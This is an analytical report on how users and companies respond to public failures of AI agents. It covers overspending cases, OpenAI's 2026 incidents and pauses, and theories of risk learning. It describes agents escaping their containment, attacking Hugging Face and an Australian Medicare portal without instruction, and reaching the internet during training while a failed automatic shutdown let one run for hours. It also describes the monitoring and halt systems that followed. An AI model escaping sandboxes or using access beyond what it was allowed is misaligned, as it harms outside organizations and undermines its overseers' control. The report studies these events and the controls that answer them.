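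Refunds are also less common than the comparison suggests. Nobody in these four cases is recorded as getting their money back, whereas Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all recovered their data. American law gives consumers limited help. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin, explains that if a consumer gives an agent the credentials to make payments from a bank account, the law presumes that its transfers are authorized, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The test for credit cards is arguably broad enough to cover such purchases too, although cardholders keep some rights to dispute them.

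American Express announced protection for mistaken purchases by registered agents in April 2026. In November it was still the only credit card provider to offer this, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*. Google's payment protocol can record which limits a user approved, but Luitel (2026) writes in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that this doesn't help once an agent has bought something without approval.

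These losses are less frightening mostly because they were small relative to the payer's means. Jenkins said that $1,000 was "not that much" but annoying for one weekend. Amazon's three overruns came to about $2.3 million, or roughly 0.004% of its revenue in an average month. A customer database, by contrast, can be worth the whole business. The account holders also bore the financial losses themselves, while PocketOS's customers suffered from a decision they had no part in.

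Money is also easier to protect. An owner who puts $300 on a prepaid card knows that an agent can't lose more than that with it, and can leave the agent unsupervised within that limit. Crane wrongly thought that the key he had made for managing domains was limited in a similar way. Repair is a natural response to an unwanted purchase because a spending cap reduces the possible damage without reducing the agent's autonomy over anything else.

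But a person who learns only to spend less may not become more careful in other ways. Jenkins now uses cheaper models for simple work. If those models make more mistakes and have the same access to files and live systems, a harmful error becomes more likely even though the bill is lower.

### Did anyone else reduce what their agents could spend?

None of these cases shows another user lowering an agent's spending limit because of what happened. Jenkins's head of engineering, who heard about one of the bills first-hand, dismissed Jenkins's ways of saving tokens because Maxio was nowhere close to spending more on AI than on people. Corey Quinn, an expert on AWS costs, responded to Amazon's overruns with sarcastic sympathy.

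Many companies introduced limits in 2026, but mainly because of their own bills. Uber used up its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months, after encouraging staff with a leaderboard that ranked teams by their AI use (Fortune, 2026). It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding agent, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). SemiAnalysis found that Uber decides requests to exceed the limit case by case. No agent had malfunctioned. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular these agents would become.

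Uber's cap limits how much work an agent does but doesn't restrict what it can access, so an engineer with budget left can still use bypass mode on a live system. The cap probably discourages very long unattended runs, which use many tokens, so it may unintentionally reduce some risky autonomy.

Other large employers have also limited AI use. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees' AI Use Because It's Too Expensive* draws on leaked messages and internal dashboards from firms including Adobe, Atlassian and Amazon, and describes one where spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month. Atlassian gives some employees a monthly allowance of $500 to $2,000, according to a summary of a Guardian report in Exploring ChatGPT's *Aaaand It's Gone*. Bills this large would explain the limits even if nobody at these firms had read about other companies' bills.

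The best evidence that stories about other people's bills matter is a July report in Fortune (2026) that such stories were making some executives wary of building on the most advanced models, which are billed by the token. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told the magazine that companies worried about costs were moving to cheaper open-source models. Amazon's cloud business profits from hosting AI models, so he is not neutral. Switching models also does not change an agent's permissions.

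Some of these stories are also hard to check. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports a consultant's claim that an unnamed client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Lichtenberg's article later attributed a $500 million month to Amazon, without explaining how the company was identified. An unconfirmed story is not useful as a case report, though it can still scare executives.

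Few consumers had let agents spend their money, so there was little permission to withdraw. Fortune (2026) reported that agents that make purchases had seen "relatively limited adoption" by April 2026, and a Visa survey cited in KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* found that only 23% of Americans trusted generative AI to handle payments. News like Fowler's may have put some people off, but people were probably wary of handing over a credit card anyway. Even Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet sells agents, told CBS News that he did not recommend using them for shopping yet.

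The most direct reaction from an onlooker is one comment in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about an unexpected bill, dev112's *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026). The commenter promised to revisit the instruction files that guide their own agents. This is only a stated intention, and instructions are a weaker barrier than a spending cap.

Some users set firmer limits from the start. In Codedojo's *OpenClaw*, a user describes giving an agent built on OpenClaw, a free and open-source program, a card that works only on Amazon's Japanese site and only up to $300 a month. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* mentions a friend of its writer who planned to give an agent a preloaded card with $100 on it. Both limits applied to new spending power and didn't reduce what an agent already had.

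## Case reports: OpenAI's 2026 incidents and its two pauses

After the Kiro outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review but kept its agents running. OpenAI went further in 2026, when it twice stopped training its most advanced models because its agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them. OpenAI both developed and used these agents, so it could switch them all off at once.

### The Hugging Face attack and the first pause

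In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their usual safeguards to see their full capabilities. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) that thousands of agents got out and hundreds joined the attack. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and moved to shut it down.

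OpenAI described its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the attack, it stopped its most advanced models from running any research job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the newest models it intended to release. Kahn dates this pause to late July, so it was probably over by the time most people heard about it. The largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued.

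OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because of early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. That policy had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level, as Forlini noted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

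OpenAI might therefore have stopped some work without the attack. But OpenAI says it halted the riskiest research jobs immediately after the attack, and it did not determine that Astra might be at the critical level until August 7. The attack better explains the first stop, while either the attack or the concern about Astra's level could explain the continuing hold on the largest run.

OpenAI said that the engineering work for its response had caused great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Before the attack, OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered most risky. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools,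 for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. The system was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't.

### Nineteen reports and the Medicare breach

After the attack, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity, which uncovered many other incidents. It published six reports on September 16, the first under a new disclosure framework, and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). By October 16 it had published 19 reports, most of them about events in May or June. The last four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the four critical, but did not discover or disclose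 them until months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

OpenAI has had more than 19 incidents. Kahn wrote in September that the company had acknowledged dozens, including cyberattacks and leaks of ChatGPT users' private images. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story. The UK AI Security Institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions is unrelated. It comes from the institute's own cyberattack tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and most of the actions were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

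A public failure led OpenAI to search its records, where it found older failures, so the many reports in September and October do not show that agents were failing more often in those months. Other companies could not have learned from the May and June incidents when they happened, because OpenAI had not yet made them public.

The best known of these incidents involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI agent broke into a government portal that publishes overall statistics on health spending and obtained material not meant for the public. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to July 18, but Hopewell's *OpenAI caught in Medicare 'hack', Australian PM reveals* (2026) puts it in June. The Australian public learned of it only in late September, from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese.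 He said that at that stage no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

Albanese called the breach unacceptable and described it in a speech at the United Nations. He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how long the company had taken to report it. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that three other government systems might have been affected. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reported that the government had ordered a forensic investigation.

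Unlike Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane, who had each given an agent access to the data it deleted, the Australian government had not delegated anything to OpenAI's agent, so it had no permissions to revoke. It could secure its portal better and put pressure on the developer. Its anger is therefore evidence of political pressure on OpenAI, but little evidence of how organizations that use agents respond to a failure.

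### The second pause

On September 20, another OpenAI model gained internet access during training. It was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it sent queries to a public chatbot. This was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its new controls a month earlier.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the model kept running for about another two and a half hours because the automatic shutdown failed.

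OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had tested the system with further simulated attacks. During the pause it also scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

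The escape alone might not have led to such a broad halt. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. According to Condon's Associated Press article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), AI companies were by then under pressure from lawmakers and technology experts to slow down. Albanese had complained to Altman that week.

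No government appears to have ordered the pause, and President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI made the decision under intense public scrutiny, and nobody outside the company can say whether it would have stopped training after the same escape if the public had been paying less attention.

Training resumed on October 1, eleven days after the escape and about six days after the announcement. OpenAI had already said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed and other problems emerged.

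### What changed when work resumed

The second round of controls was stricter than the first, although OpenAI did not describe all of it until November.

| Control | After the first pause | After the second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | More barriers between risky research jobs and the internet | No live internet access during training of the most advanced models |
| Tests of containment | Continuous testing, with plans to automate more of it | Continual tests by OpenAI's strongest models |
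| Stopping a model | Staff expected to pause work if they could not rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes | A central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt |
| Wider use | Plans to rewrite the Preparedness Framework | A review before staff can use a model, and another before release |

The ban on internet access is the clearest reduction in what the agents could reach. It came with a campaign to find weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL. Training had restarted on October 1. If the flaws already existed then, OpenAI resumed work without knowing all the weaknesses in its defenses.

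The central halt system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* addresses the kind of problem that kept the model running on September 20. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop models' output if it goes down itself. But the 35 seconds start only when someone or something decides to intervene, so the system does not shorten the time it takes to notice a problem or judge whether an alert is real.

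Reviews before wider use took longer to develop. On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. These reviews come before wider use, so they would not necessarily prevent an escape during training.

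### How much the pauses prove

The pauses show that a failure can lead an organization to stop using its agents, even when stopping is expensive. By this report's definitions, OpenAI was briefly deterred and then made repairs. The ban on live internet access is also a lasting deterrent, because it keeps agents in training, even unsupervised ones, from reaching other people's systems.

But the next escape OpenAI reported came only two months after it discovered the Hugging Face attack. Kahn concluded that the August measures were insufficient. The lack of reported incidents between those dates is weak evidence that the measures worked even temporarily, because OpenAI had taken months to find or disclose some earlier failures.

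OpenAI also had reasons to stop that most users of agents don't have. Its agents had attacked outsiders, including government agencies, that could complain publicly, and a written policy committed it to pausing in some circumstances. A small company whose coding agent damages only its own data faces no such pressure, and it would have to find another way to do the work if it stopped.

The pauses also did not limit what OpenAI's customers could let their own agents do. They applied only to research and internal use, so a developer running one of OpenAI's released models in bypass mode could have kept doing so during both pauses. The news may have made some customers more cautious, but OpenAI's decision to pause its own work is not evidence of that.

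In this case, other AI developers come closest to people who heard about a failure and had to decide whether to change their own behavior. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes in their own internal tests, according to Axios. In August, after OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported. By early September, Anthropic said it had built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic seems to have responded by adding a safeguard without pausing, though it may have had better controls to begin with, or might have built the tool anyway because of its own incidents.

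By late September, the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown in AI development. Such a call is a weaker sign of caution than pausing their own work, because a company loses more ground to its competitors by pausing alone than by joining a slowdown that binds them all.

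## Theory: why a public failure might deter, and why it might not

OpenAI paused its training after its own agents failed, and it knew a great deal about what they had done. But most users learn of a failure from a post about what happened to a stranger's database. Research on risk and on organizations gives reasons why such a post might make them more careful and why it might not.

### The premises of deterrence

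The argument for deterrence depends on a failure telling people something they didn't know. Before April 2026, a Railway customer might have thought that a key made for managing web domains could do nothing else, and the PocketOS deletion showed otherwise. After the Grenfell Tower fire in London in June 2017, Sandman, who writes about risk communication, wrote that people anywhere in the world whose buildings had similar cladding would immediately want to find out whether they faced the same risk. But readers have to recognize that their situation is similar. Crane did not know that his key was dangerous, so a story about someone else's key might not have alarmed him.

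A vivid failure should make users more cautious, because people judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example, a tendency psychologists call the availability heuristic. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) cites research in which asking people to imagine an event, such as committing an armed robbery and getting arrested, raised their estimate of how likely it was and sometimes changed their behavior. A database that vanished in nine seconds is easy to imagine. However, a vivid story can frighten people more than the evidence justifies, and they may have forgotten it by the time they next choose an agent's permissions.

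Deterrence also works better when the person delegating bears the loss. Grigorev nearly lost his own course platform and changed how he worked. At PocketOS, the car rental firms bore much of the damage. An employee who gives an agent too much access risks the employer's data and may be under pressure to use AI more, as Amazon's engineers were.

Finally, some users know the risk and accept it because they don't think caution is worth what they would give up. Willison (2025) quoted the programmer Steve Yegge, who had given an agent access to his live Google Cloud systems, where it promptly wiped a database password and locked his network. Yegge called running agents with permission checks disabled "dangerous and stupid", and said that only people willing to take such risks with their code or live systems should do it. He also said that giving his agents more and more freedom was one of his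 favorite things to do. He would learn little from news of another accident.

### Does careless delegation limit itself?

Even if individuals don't learn from failures, markets might punish careless companies, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect companies to be constantly tempted to let AI systems carry out larger tasks from start to finish, which makes the systems harder to understand and control. They argue that the resulting risks act as "a natural check against ceding too much control". They expect market forces to be the main restraint, with regulation in support, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

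Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They believe that safety helped cause these differences in commercial success. But this is only a handful of companies, and because a regulator revoked Cruise's license, the case is evidence for regulation as much as for market discipline.

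Narayanan and Kapoor think human approval of every action either turns into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They favor audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and reversible actions. The natural check they describe would therefore often lead to fixes rather than a return to approving every action, so an increase in autonomy would not refute their argument.

They also say the check fails when companies can pass the costs of neglecting safety on to others or when customers can't judge how safe a product is. It also matters how clearly people can assign blame. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the product failed, but researchers still dispute how much harm social media feeds cause. Agent failures fall somewhere between the two. Nobody disputes that an agent deleted PocketOS's data, but Crane and many onlookers disagreed about who was to blame.

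The main objection comes from *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative users, such as hospitals and courts, but that the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can adopt software that predicts sepsis, but its doctors can consult ChatGPT without asking anyone. The article cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

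The AI Futures Project also points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. X briefly took it down, and according to the article, millions of people kept trusting it after it returned. The article gives no usage figures, and users of an offensive chatbot lose far less than the owner of a deleted database. The point about institutions applies better to agents. A single developer can turn on bypass mode, so careful policies at most companies do not stop the least careful people from taking risks.

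Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the most aggressive users will also have the most accidents and go out of business, but that may take a long time. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 unsupervised sessions a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a destructive error. About 90% of such firms would get through the first year without such an error, and about 61% would get through five years. Although frequent errors would hurt a firm quickly, it could profit for years from a rare but ruinous risk because it saves the cost of supervision.

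### How repeated success makes a risk look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 despite a known problem with its booster rockets. For years, engineers had documented erosion of the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. But the shuttles kept returning safely, and people at NASA took each flight as further evidence that the erosion was acceptable.

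Pressure to keep to the launch schedule also reversed the burden of proof. Engineers at first had to show that a flight was safe, but eventually anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the O-rings could fail in the freezing temperatures forecast for the morning. The launch went ahead, and *Challenger* broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

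Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. An organization departs from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetition people stop seeing the departure as a violation. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe, whereas Yegge knows that his practice is dangerous.

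In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes at length. Rehberger writes that companies treat language model output as reliable although the models do not consistently follow instructions. He says companies let agents take consequential actions, usually without trouble, then gradually drop human oversight because "it worked last time" and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

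Rehberger was especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about this danger before it caused a headline-grabbing economic loss, which leaves open the possibility that such a loss would make people care. A clean record is less reassuring for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker may not have tried yet.

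The deletions at Replit and PocketOS were accidents, and they did make headlines. Vaughan's theory suggests that the effect of such headlines will be limited. A developer who leaves an agent unsupervised once, to meet a deadline, and finds that all went well is more likely to do it again. The developer's own uneventful sessions keep adding up after the news story has disappeared. NASA's engineers at least saw damaged seals from their own flights, whereas an agent that has come close to deleting a database may leave no sign of it. (Experiments on near misses test how people interpret such escapes when they do notice them.)

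Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this kind of drift:

- Production pressure makes safety steps look like delays and puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from those who could act on them, because of the way an organization divides its work and passes reports upward.
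- Erosion of independent oversight happens when the people who check a risky activity grow too close to those who carry it out.

They write about companies that develop advanced AI, but the same mechanisms could also affect companies that use agents. Amazon's target for weekly AI use resembles production pressure, the deletion of a reference to AI from its document about outages resembles structural secrecy, and one engineer's account of skipped code review resembles weaker oversight. A developer who works alone, like Grigorev, has no reporting lines to block a warning and no independent reviewer, so the only mechanisms left are deadlines and a run of good luck.

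Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They acknowledge that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also concede that the changes they see at AI companies could be signs of organizations learning under difficult conditions. Some users of agents may also have no established safety standard to drift from. Barkett and colleagues point out that a new technology has no mature standard, so whatever people commonly do becomes the standard.

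### Other people's accidents

Normalization of deviance concerns people's own records. Cook and Woods, in *Distancing Through Differencing*, describe an obstacle to learning from someone else's. Even in very good organizations, people can dwell on how another group's accident differs from their own situation and conclude that it has nothing to teach them. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* applies the idea to software. Engineers who read about an outage may decide that the developers involved were fools and that they themselves would never have made such a mistake. The blog recommends working out why the decision made sense to the person who made it.

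The reply on Railway's forum that faulted Crane for leaving a production key in a random file fits this description well.

Some differences between a user's setup and the one that failed do matter, though, because they would have prevented the accident. A sandbox that keeps an agent away from live data is therefore a good reason to feel safer after reading about PocketOS, but a firmly worded rule is not.

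People do not always distance themselves, either. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes a gathering where software teams presented their outages to one another. Every time, listeners said that they could see how the outage had happened, or that something similar had happened to them. But they were specialists who heard detailed accounts from the people involved. Someone scrolling past Crane's post had less information and no particular reason to look for similarities.

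### When is it reasonable to ignore a failure?

Users can also be right to carry on after a public failure. Bayesian updating, which combines an existing belief with new evidence, gives a way to work out when.

Suppose a user believes that an agent makes one destructive error in every 10,000 sessions, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had watched 10,000 sessions and seen one error. They then learn about a million further sessions. If *k* of those ended in a destructive error, the new estimate is

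(1 + *k*) / (10,000 + 1,000,000).

(The original belief is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9,999.) Suppose also that an error would cost $20,000, and that supervising a session would prevent it but take $5 worth of the user's time.

| Errors in the million sessions | New estimate | Expected loss per unsupervised session | Is supervision worth $5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 505,000 | 4 cents | No |
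| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | $2 | No |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 1,009 | About $20 | Yes |

How a user should respond to a viral failure depends on how many other failures went unreported. If there were no others in the million sessions, the user should worry much less than before. If there were 99 others, the user should not change their estimate. If there were 999, agents are about ten times as dangerous as the user thought, and ignoring the story would be reckless. The user might hear of exactly one failure in all three cases, so they can't tell from the story which case is true.

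OpenAI's experience suggests that the number can be substantial. The attack on Hugging Face led it to search its records, where it found dozens of incidents that the public hadn't known about. But those came from a company testing unreleased models, and many were less serious than a lost database, so an ordinary developer can't use them to work out which row of the table applies. That would take counts of both sessions and failures from a vendor.

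The example also illustrates distancing. Suppose there were 1,000 errors, but the user dismisses 990 of them as other people's carelessness while still counting all million sessions. The estimate becomes 11 in 1,010,000, or about 1 in 92,000. The user concludes that agents are nine times safer than previously believed, although the evidence showed that agents were ten times as dangerous. The mistake is to exclude careless people's failures but keep their successes. If careful people ran 100,000 of the sessions and had ten errors, the correct estimate for a careful user is 11 in 110,000, or 1 in 10,000, so being careful justifies keeping the original estimate but not lowering it.

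In this model, a clean personal record is some evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call the inference from past success logically invalid. But the evidence is usually weak. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000 sessions, about 37% of users would get through 1,000 sessions without an error. A developer running ten sessions a day would need nearly three years to gather the 10,000 sessions' worth of experience assumed here, so most people who are that confident must be relying on what others have told them.

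The calculation treats all sessions as alike, although a better model or a broader key can make old records irrelevant. It also counts only how often errors happen, but one failure can reveal a kind of error the reader had never thought of, such as a domain key that can also delete databases. Checking for that weakness may take a few minutes, so it is worthwhile even for someone who has no reason to supervise every session.

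### Reading about a risk and living with it

People don't usually make these calculations, and how they learned about a risk affects how they respond to it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Israel choices between gambles for real money. Half read a description of each gamble, including the odds. The others could press two unlabeled buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, then chose one to play for money.

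One of the six problems resembles the choice between supervising an agent and leaving it alone. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who read the odds, but only 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

Across the six problems, the share of people choosing the better option differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points. In every problem, people who read the odds acted as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who learned from experience acted as if they were less likely. This difference is called the description-experience gap.

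Much of the gap came from small samples. Students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. Some critics think this sampling error explains the whole gap, but Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that it doesn't. If users of AI agents are overconfident only because they haven't seen a failure, publishing accurate failure rates should correct them, but it may not if they also give too little weight to failures they know about.

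The experiment's rare outcomes had probabilities of 2.5% to 20%, and destructive agent errors are likely to be much rarer. Later studies found smaller gaps for rare outcomes, and Hertwig and Wulff report an average gap of 13.3 percentage points for probabilities of 5% or less. But if 1 in 10,000 sessions had a destructive error, a developer running ten sessions a day would need nearly two years to have an even chance of seeing one. Most daily users would therefore have no experience of such a failure.

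Hertwig and Wulff use the gap to predict how people respond to real dangers. Someone who has only read about agents deleting databases should overestimate the risk, while someone who uses agents every day and has not read about failures should underestimate it. When people have both kinds of information, their own experience often outweighs what they have read, and a warning has more effect before a series of safe experiences than after it. Incident reports should therefore deter people who are thinking of trying an agent more than those who already rely on one, even though established users are more likely to have given their agents access to something valuable.

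The effect of a report may depend on its form. Hertwig and Wulff see description and experience as two ends of a scale and think stories keep more of the original experience than statistics do. A detailed account like Grigorev's might therefore affect a daily user more than a failure rate would, even though the rate is better evidence.

People who suffer a failure probably react differently from people who read about it. Extreme losses can produce the "hot-stove effect", named after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and then avoids cold ones too. A user who gives up agents after a disaster won't find out whether they have improved. But people who can't easily avoid the risk may become bolder again. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of young drivers who took fewer risks after a severe collision, then more again in the third month, though still fewer than before it. Lemkin returned to Replit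 within days and gave its agent more work over the following months.

### Predictions that the evidence can test

| Theory | What should happen after a public failure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures carry information | Users with the same weakness as the victim fix it, and others change little | Affected users react no more than anyone else |
| Vivid events are easily recalled | Caution rises sharply after a widely seen story and fades within weeks | Obscure failures change behavior as much as famous ones |
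| Losses fall on those who delegate | Business owners restrict agents more than employees do | Employees restrict agents just as much |
| Careless delegation limits itself | Careless companies add controls or lose business, and harm per task falls | Careless companies grow as fast as careful ones |
| The most aggressive users set the pace | Typical users tighten their settings while bypass mode and the longest unattended runs keep growing | The heaviest risk-takers also pull back |
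| Normalization of deviance | Users grant more autonomy as their own uneventful sessions accumulate, even with the same tools and safeguards | Autonomy rises only when models or safeguards improve |
| Distancing | Readers blame the victim and do not check their own permissions | Readers who blame the victim check as often as others |
| Description-experience gap | News deters newcomers more than daily users | Daily users react at least as strongly |

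A fall in the autonomy users give agents after a scandal would fit several of these theories. So would no change, since users who reason well and users who think only careless people have accidents may both do nothing. Telling users the number of unreported failures would help separate these two groups. If the number turned out to be high, only the users who reason well would become more cautious.

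Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish learning from the normalization of risk at AI companies. A company that is learning should change its safety policies when new safety information arrives, while one that is normalizing risk should loosen them in response to competition. Researchers could apply the same test to companies that use agents by checking whether they widen the agents' permissions after a safety improvement or after a rival starts moving faster. They would need dated records of the companies' settings, which few outsiders can see.

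## Experiments: near misses and visible errors

Dated records of users' settings are scarce, but an experimenter can give many people the same decision and vary only what they know about an earlier event. Psychologists have run such experiments with people who hear about a narrow escape from disaster and with people who watch software make mistakes. The results seem to conflict, because hearing about a narrow escape often makes people bolder, while watching software make mistakes makes them warier.

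Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to empty a test database, and the agent empties the live one instead. A colleague happened to copy the live data that morning for an unrelated report, so the developer restores it in ten minutes. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. The developer didn't know about the copy when giving the agent access to live data, so the copy doesn't make that decision any wiser. Concluding that the access was fine because the data was recovered is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of its risk.

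### How people judge a lucky escape

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested for outcome bias among students and NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions ended in mission success, a near miss or failure. They gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and a success, but significantly different ratings after a failure. The NASA participants showed this pattern too, although the agency had lost *Challenger* after years of near misses.

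A lenient rating does no harm by itself, so Dillon and Tinsley then had participants make risky choices themselves. In one experiment, everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. In one task, students operated a vehicle day by day, knowing its wheels could be damaged, and their pay depended on the results. Participants who knew about the near misses tended to choose the riskier option.

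Those participants might have taken a mission's survival as some evidence that missions are safe. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If agent users behave the same way, a developer could correctly state that an agent runs a destructive command in one session in 10,000 and still switch to bypass mode because the last such command did no harm. A researcher who asked only for the developer's estimate would miss the change.

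People respond to hurricanes in a similar way. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argue that hearing about storms that spared people by luck can make the next storm seem less dangerous, and people who see little danger rarely prepare. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared three groups facing a hurricane threat: people who had heard about a near miss that did no damage, people who had heard about one with conspicuous bad consequences, and people who had heard about no near miss. Those who had heard about the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves.

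In the 2015 experiment, participants' general appetite for risk was the same in every group, but a harmless near miss made them more optimistic, and this optimism accounted for their weaker precautions. A near miss could therefore lead even a careful developer to take weaker precautions.

Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, offers another explanation, which is that people neglect the base rate (how often failures happen in general) because they focus on the details of one case. According to construal level theory, this is more likely when people think concretely, as developers probably do in the middle of a task.

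### Disasters that did not occur and disasters that almost happened

A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risk afterwards, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to take precautions. The pattern held when participants considered evacuating their homes before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise in these hazards.

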